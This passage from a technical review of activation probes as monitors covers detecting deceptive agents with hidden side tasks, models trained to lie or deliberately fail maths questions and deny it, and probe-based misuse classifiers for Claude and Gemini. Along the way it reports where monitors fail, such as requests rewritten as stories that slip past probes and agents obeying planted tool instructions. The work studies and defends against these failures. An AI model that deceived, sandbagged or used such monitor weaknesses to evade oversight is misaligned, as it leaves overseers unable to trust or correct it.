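| EFC (early-fusion covariance) | the last question and reply | compresses each token's activations to 64 numbers, then uses their averages and how they vary together | 0.997 |
| Axial | the last question and reply | a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers | 0.998 |

The figures for the first two types are averages over separate single-layer probes.

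To test the probes as monitors, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the models as agents on two sets of simulated computer tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, they also told the agent to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the reply "No" with its score for "Yes". They compared the probes with text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

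The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, slightly above the best text monitors' 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was much wider at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of steps that the EFC probe flagged after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the share Kimi K3 flagged as a text monitor.

Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the same steps they used for testing, so the false-positive rate on new tasks could differ. The probes also didn't do best in every comparison. On Kimi K3's own SHADE-Arena runs, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more of these steps than any probe, although this counts the provider's refusals to process a transcript as alarms.

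### Why the linear probes fell behind

Linear probes sometimes did as well as the other three types. On SHADE-Arena, all four types were within 0.05 AUROC of each other on most of the larger models, and on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear probe caught the most steps at a 1% false positive rate. The main exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.89, the MLP 0.94, and the EFC and axial probes 0.98.

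The EFC and axial probes read more tokens than the linear and MLP probes, so their advantage doesn't measure interference alone. On BashArena with Kimi K3, the EFC and axial probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 with each of three follow-up questions, while the linear and MLP probes scored 0.73 to 0.85. Nonlinear processing of the last token helped little, so most of the missing information was probably in other tokens or in combinations of layers. A linear probe that reads all the tokens and layers would test this. The part of the EFC probe that uses only averages is already such a probe.

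The MLP and linear probes are a better comparison because they read the same activations. On held-out transcripts, the MLP made about 40% fewer ranking errors. Superposition could explain the gap, but so could the labels, many of which depend on a combination of two facts. For example, the reply "No" to "Did you answer accurately?" is false if the first answer was honest, and "Yes" is false if it was dishonest. Even without interference, a weighted sum of one feature for "the first answer was honest" and another for "the reply is yes" can't separate true replies from false ones. A linear probe needs the model to have a feature for the combination, whereas an MLP can compute the combination itself.

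The linear probes may also have been undertrained. Their error was still falling at the highest learning rate Hollinsworth and colleagues tried. Adding training data continued to help on SHADE-Arena up to the full training set, which suggests gaps in the data caused some of the remaining errors.

### What an AUROC of 0.979 can hide

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, the earlier example of a high AUROC with low recall, looks for reports that contradict what an agent saw or did, such as a claim to have deleted emails when no deletion took place. The test covers 37 runs with falsification and 295 runs without it, and a run's score is the highest score of any token. The last column shows the recall we would expect from the AUROC of 0.979 if the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width:

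| False positives per harmless turn | Runs caught, of 37 | Recall | Recall expected from the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 18.9% | 71% |
| 2% | 21 | 56.8% | 79% |
| 5% | 37 | 100% | 89% |

The comparison is rough because the false-positive rate counts turns while AUROC compares runs. Still, most runs with falsification appear to score just below the top 1% or 2% of harmless turns, and those top turns barely affect AUROC. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is also uncertain because there are only 37 positive runs, and its 95% interval is about 9% to 34%.

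Assuming that the harmless turns come from the same 295 runs, all the false alarms must fall in about seven runs or fewer. At this threshold the probe misses 30 of the 37 positive runs, and each of these ranks below every harmless run with an alarm. If more than 2.6% of the harmless runs had an alarm, the AUROC would therefore be below 0.979. Independent false alarms at a rate of 1% per turn would affect about 15% of harmless runs, since runs in the benchmark last about 16 turns on average.

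Repeated alarms in the same few runs suggest a lasting cause, such as a recurring topic or phrase. The probe could have learned a cue in training, a strong feature could be interfering with it, or the labeller could have missed a deception. Someone could read all seven runs to settle whether any were mislabelled. If the topic or phrase was equally common in both classes of the training data, interference would be more likely than a learned cue.

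*AgentDecept* replays transcripts from Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, to obtain activations. The probe therefore measures how GLM represents a finished transcript that it didn't write. It may miss a falsification because GLM didn't detect the contradiction, even if Gemini represented it clearly when writing the report. Testing an open model on its own transcripts would remove this uncertainty.

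### When the labels may be wrong

Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, a model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may repeat it without any sense that it is false. In either case, a probe that doesn't flag the denial would be right, but the test would count it as a miss.

Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid this by training 13 models whose written reasoning shows that they know what they deny. For example, some models use the user's gender in translations but deny knowing it. A Goldowsky-Dill-style probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies but 0.75 on these trained models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. If the scores followed bell curves, an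 AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, so the threshold set on harmless text also fit poorly.

A control experiment helps explain the drop. Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, without training it to lie. The probe's AUROC was 0.68, so the probe can fail even without such training. It had learned from simple facts and did not generalize to this kind of secret.

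Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested the axial probe on seven such models and one of their own, retraining it on each model's activations. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, so most of these models contained a readable signal. It was only 0.63 on a model that deliberately fails maths questions in English and denies it, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of this behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that without such an example, the model may not believe that it has the hidden goal, in which case the AUROC was low because the model's denials were wrongly labelled as deceptive.

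Labels can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Cooney and colleagues checked a widely used dataset in which models answer dangerous-knowledge questions incorrectly when a prompt emphasises the potential for harm. An automated checker disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If the checker was right every time, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 0.765 on that dataset. Scoring a probe against corrected labels would show how many of its apparent errors are real.

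### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Like the birth-year probe without a penalty, a deception probe may read a direction that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true or false. A truth probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. When they removed the probe's direction from the activations, the model changed its answer on 18.1% of the statements, so the direction affects the model's behaviour, but most answers didn't depend on it.

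Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's score into contributions from 16,384 features. Removing the 16 features whose vectors overlap most with the probe vector changed 6.1% of answers. Removing 16 features chosen for their contribution to the score changed 17.6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 0.8%. The difference between the first two results fits the additive model, in which an inactive feature adds nothing to the score.

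Jayabahu found that the more accurate truth probe can have less influence on behaviour. Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals. When the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% as the mixed probe's direction was added at various strengths, compared with 16% to 93% for the ally-only direction. In the simple model above, the ally-only direction includes the prescribed answer, which is closer to what the model is about to write.

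If a monitoring probe reads a direction that the model doesn't use, later training could change that direction without visibly changing the model's behaviour. Developers would therefore have to retest the probe after each round of training.

### No study has isolated interference

None of the studies reviewed here has traced a deception probe's errors to interference from superposition. The strongest results only limit how many errors interference could cause. Natarajan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.993 on some datasets after training on similar data. If the scores followed bell curves, those probes would miss about 13% of deceptive examples at a 1% false positive rate. Interference, ambiguous labels and all other remaining causes would together account for that 13%. Probes perform much worse on new kinds of deception, and some of that loss could come from interference that better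 training data would cancel.

Applying Tiwari and colleagues' method to a probe's false alarms could directly test what causes them. If the same few features caused most of the false alarms and were more common in the deceptive training examples, the problem would be the training data. If those features were equally common in both classes, the problem would be strong interference from them, which retraining may cancel. If the interference were diffuse, many unrelated features would each contribute a little, and the mixture would change from one false alarm to the next.

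That last pattern would be hard to establish with current autoencoders. Tiwari and colleagues' autoencoder has a normalised reconstruction error of 0.21, and many small contributions could easily be lost in an error of that size. A researcher could instead train a linear probe and a small nonlinear one on the same single activation vector, using examples in which deception doesn't depend on a combination of simpler facts. If the nonlinear probe still made far fewer errors on new examples, two leading explanations would be interference and features that don't fit a single direction.

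## Misuse monitoring on real traffic

A misuse monitor on a live product checks every token of every conversation, and almost none of the conversations contain an attack. Some conversations are hundreds of thousands of tokens long. After each alarm, the company either refuses the customer's request or pays to have it examined more closely.

### Rare targets and precision

In the running example, a matched filter with a threshold of 0.5 fires on 0.07% of tokens without the target. If the target is active on 1 token in 10,000, a million tokens contain 100 with the target. The probe catches nearly all of them but also fires on about 690 others, so its precision is only about 13%, although its AUROC is above 0.99999. If the target is active on 1 token in a million, precision falls below 0.2%.

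An alarm multiplies the odds that the target is present by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, about 1,450 here. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that attacks make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of real traffic, so benchmark F1 scores, which depend on precision, are a poor guide to how a deployed monitor performs.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's answer could do substantial harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training texts. On six other datasets, each split evenly between high-stakes and low-stakes texts, the average AUROC was above 0.91. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts, and the best language model they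 tested as a classifier caught 55%.

### One verdict for many tokens

A monitor has to turn its token scores into one decision about a conversation. To catch a brief attack, it can flag a conversation whenever the highest token score exceeds the threshold, which is called max pooling. If each of n harmless tokens causes a false alarm independently with probability p, the chance of at least one is

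1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a per-token false-positive rate of 0.07%, the chance of at least one false positive in 1,000 tokens is about 50%. Cutting that chance to 0.1% requires a per-token rate of one in a million, and therefore a threshold of about 0.74. At that threshold, the probe misses about 5% of targets that appear on a single token with coefficient 1, and about 94% of those with coefficient 0.5.

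Mean pooling averages the scores of all tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, this reduces the standard deviation of independent interference from 0.156 to 0.005, but it also reduces a single-token target from 1 to 0.001, which is too small to detect against the remaining interference. Mean pooling works better than max pooling for a faint target that persists across tokens. A coefficient of 0.1 on every token raises the mean by 20 standard deviations of the averaged interference, while max pooling at a threshold of 0.74 would miss such a conversation 98% of the time.

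Longer conversations make both methods worse at finding a short attack. The last column gives the number of tokens on which a target with coefficient 1 must appear for the mean to catch it 95% of the time, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless conversations:

| Tokens in the conversation | Max pooling: threshold for 0.1% false alarms | Single-token targets missed | False alarms if the threshold stays at 0.74 | Mean pooling: target tokens needed |
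|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 5% | 0.1% | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 11% | 1% | 74 |
| 100,000 | 0.88 | 22% | 10% | 234 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 34% | 63% | 740 |

Learned pooling is meant to give relevant tokens more weight. An attention probe uses a second set of weights to rate each token's importance, then averages the token scores in proportion to those ratings. This helps only while the important tokens aren't too heavily outnumbered. A token that counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one has about half of the total weight in a 1,000-token conversation but only about 0.1% in a million-token one.

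### Correlated tokens

Neighbouring tokens share many active features, so a probe's errors on them come in runs. If every ten consecutive tokens had identical interference, a 1,000-token conversation would have only 100 independent chances of a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, 7% of harmless conversations would then raise one, instead of the 50% expected if all tokens were independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without any assumption about dependence, the conversation rate can lie anywhere between p and np, where p is the token error rate and n is the number of tokens. Here that range is 0.07% to 69%, so an operator who knows only the token error rate can't predict how many harmless conversations will raise an alarm.

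Correlation between tokens makes max pooling look better but averaging less useful. Averaging ten independent tokens cuts the standard deviation of the interference from 0.156 to 0.049. If neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by 10% with each further token, averaging ten tokens cuts the standard deviation only to 0.133.

Correlation across a whole conversation, for example from a shared topic, is worse for the mean. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the mean never drops below 0.049, however long the conversation is. A target with coefficient 1 then has to occupy about 23% of the tokens for the mean to detect it reliably.

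### Attacks hidden in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They made these long prompts by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless versions started from real coding requests and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested the probes on harmless conversations about security, written to resemble attacks that build up over several turns.

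| Classifier | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe | maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | learned weights over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | learned weights over the whole prompt | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
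| Windowed attention probe | highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | reads the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

Both linear probes learn their weights the same way, so nearly all of the difference between the first two rows comes from pooling and its associated threshold. The layer must have contained a linearly readable signal for almost all the long attacks, but mean pooling obscured it.

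The moving average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, which steadies the score only slightly, about as much as averaging three independent tokens. On short harmless coding prompts, this probe had a false-positive rate of 1.0%. If errors were independent, the rate on the long versions would have been about 60%, even if the short prompts were as long as 10,000 tokens. The observed rate was only 13.6%, so the errors were strongly clustered.

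Part of the increase comes from the choice of threshold. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts, and in the running example a threshold that suits 1,000-token conversations gives false alarms on 63% of million-token ones. A higher threshold for long prompts would have caused fewer false alarms but more misses.

Adding long prompts to the training data fixed the attention probe but made training take 22 times as much compute. The windowed probe did nearly as well without training on long prompts, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for their further experiments. It passes each activation vector through a small network before pooling, so it isn't a linear probe, and its advantage over the linear probes doesn't come from pooling alone.

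The best pooling method depends on what the probe is meant to detect. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the mean and learned weights did better than the maximum, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on most of its text.

### Alarms while the model is writing

A monitor that reads the model's answer can stop it partway, but only if the alarm comes early enough. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tests how early probes raise the alarm on a harmless failure with a clear beginning, in which a model starts repeating itself and never stops. Each threshold was set so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses raised any alarm. In Apertus-8B, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the best layer's probe flagged seven times as large a share of the 256 tokens before the loop as the worst layer's.

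In two of the three models De Negri and colleagues tested, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop, and in the third it came after the loop had started. AUROC can't show this difference because they computed it from each response's highest score, which usually came from deep inside the loop.

Accumulating evidence over tokens can speed up detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares scoring tokens one at a time with CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. At the same false-alarm rate, a linear score for single tokens took 31 tokens to detect the start of a made-up passage, a nonlinear score for single tokens took 18, and CUSUM with a learned score took 11 to 13 among the passages it caught. Most of the gain therefore came from better scores, and about a quarter came from accumulation.

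### Thresholds from whole conversations

Since token errors are correlated, an operator should set the threshold by running the complete monitor on harmless conversations and counting how many raise an alarm. Unlabelled live traffic works for this because attacks are rare. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the operator lets 0.1% of all conversations raise an alarm, attacks can account for at most a tenth of the alarms. The resulting threshold is slightly higher than one set on harmless conversations alone.

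Gao works out how many harmless conversations are necessary. Suppose the operator uses the highest score among m of them as the threshold, and wants to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most α. The guarantee fails only if all m scores happen to fall below the level that a share α of harmless conversations exceeds. The chance of this is (1 − α)ᵐ, so m must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

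For a rate of 5%, that is 59 conversations, and for 0.1% it is about 3,000. The conversations must be independent, so a thousand that begin with the same boilerplate provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. The calculation does not estimate how many attacks the probe will catch.

Gao tested such thresholds on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters planted instructions while using tools. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would obey them. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of cases, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow false alarms on 10% of cases, raised them on 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases. The test was small, with two fewer positive cases than Gao had required in advance, but it illustrates how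 a threshold can fail when new cases differ from those used to set it.

How strict the threshold should be depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as the miss rate and 25 times as heavily as the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions. They considered it acceptable to flag some people who ask about hacking for legitimate reasons, but not people who ask about something else.

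### Harmless examples from the product

Harmless training texts should contain the strong features that occur in the monitored traffic, so that the probe can learn to cancel them. McKenzie and colleagues' probe had not learned to cancel the effect of the word "emergency". It classified a question about leaving through an "emergency exit" with a food delivery as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed that word. This happened even though they had already filtered out training texts that a simple word count could classify too easily.

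Adding as few as 32 labelled texts from the same sources as the test datasets raised the probes' AUROC noticeably, and with more of these texts the probes outperformed the best language-model classifier. Half of the added texts were high-stakes, so the gain doesn't come from harmless examples alone. A company has plenty of harmless traffic but may have no confirmed attacks on a new product. Extra harmless emails didn't help Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam probes on text messages, which is a reason to collect examples from the product itself rather than from a convenient source.

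The windowed attention probe still flagged 6.7% of short harmless security questions and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations, even though Kramár and colleagues had trained it on harmless examples of the same kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% and 19.7%, so some of these requests may be hard for any method to tell from attacks.

### A probe as the first of two stages

If no threshold catches enough attacks without blocking too many harmless conversations, a probe can pass suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier instead of blocking them. In the running example, suppose the probe may escalate 5.5% of harmless 1,000-token conversations instead of 0.1%. If errors are independent, the threshold drops from 0.74 to 0.60. The miss rate for single-token targets then falls from 5% to 0.6% at coefficient 1, and from 94% to 75% at coefficient 0.5. The stronger classifier can't recover the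 targets that are still missed, because the probe doesn't pass them on.

Anthropic built a system of this kind to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to read prompts and answers. This added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then tested linear probes as a replacement in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A probe that used the maximum of a moving average performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but a mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier they tested.

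They also give the compute for two stages as the first stage's compute plus f times the second's, where f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage escalates. If the probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, the second classifier uses 25%, and f is 5.5%, the total is about 1.5%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A linear probe reads the activations of all layers while Claude writes its answer. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so that training didn't push the probe to score the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmful. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a fine-tuned language model also scores the exchange, and the system classifies it using a weighted average of the two scores.

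The system ran on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic with blocking turned off. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, about 55,000 of every million exchanges would go to the second stage and 500 would end in a refusal. The flagged traffic includes any real attacks the system caught, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of all traffic. If 100 of the million exchanges were attacks and the system caught them all, its precision would be 20%.

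They compared four systems, each of which paid testers had tried to break. A serious vulnerability is a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
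| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it cuts compute to an eighth of what the two-stage system without one uses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a general audience, reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older system in this table flagged only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that system is about a third, and the system without a probe flagged less than the one with it. The last three rows list too few vulnerabilities to rank those systems by security.

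Kramár and colleagues' two-stage system was similar, except that the probe classified both the clear positives and the clear negatives and passed on only the cases in between. It cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made fewer weighted errors, although the uncertainty was wide enough that Flash alone could be the more accurate of the two by that measure.

The rule for choosing which texts to escalate has to work when the target is rare. McKenzie and colleagues sent the texts with scores closest to the median to a second classifier. That makes sense when half of the texts are high-stakes, but in live traffic almost every text near the median is harmless. The second classifier would then check ordinary conversations instead of suspicious ones.

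### Detectors with different errors

Combining detectors helps only if they make different errors. If two equally good detectors had independent interference, averaging their scores would cut the standard deviation of the interference from 0.156 to 0.110 and the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.07% to 0.0003%. If their interference had a correlation of 0.9, the rate would fall only to 0.05%. Two probes trained for the same target on the same activation vector usually end up with similar weights, so their interference is nearly the same. A second detector is more useful if it reads other layers or the text itself.

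Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Claude's safeguards. A probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes on fewer layers always did worse. This fits the reasoning above, since combining more layers gives a probe more dimensions in which to separate the target from other features. However, the improvement may also come from including layers that represent the target more clearly.

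Averaging the probe's score with that of a small text classifier worked better than either alone, and better than averaging two text classifiers. The probe and the text classifier also had less correlated scores than the two text classifiers did. These correlations were measured on attacks, so the result mainly concerns missed attacks. On harmless scientific requests, the probe raised more false alarms than the text classifiers.

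Gao notes that the activations are a fixed function of the text the model has read, so an ideal reader of that text could do at least as well as a probe. The probe's advantage is that the guarded model has already processed the text with far more computation than a small text classifier can use.

### Attackers, and how far to rely on activations

Anthropic argues in its summary that attackers find it much harder to manipulate Claude's activations than its answers. The evidence from Gemini is less reassuring. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as stories and kept those that still produced harmful answers. The windowed attention probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't optimised the stories against either. McKenzie and colleagues add that someone with access to a model's weights can design inputs to fool a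 probe.

Anthropic also uses other defences against misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which Claude judges the safety of a conversation after each response. With Claude Fable 5 and a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The comparison can't reveal attacks that both methods miss, but Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

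Activations may become a more important source of evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into words, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Those tools are a different method from linear probes, and the monitors mainly target unwanted behaviour by the model itself rather than misuse by users. The system against weapons misuse already relies more heavily on a linear probe, because its second classifier never reads an exchange that the probe lets through.
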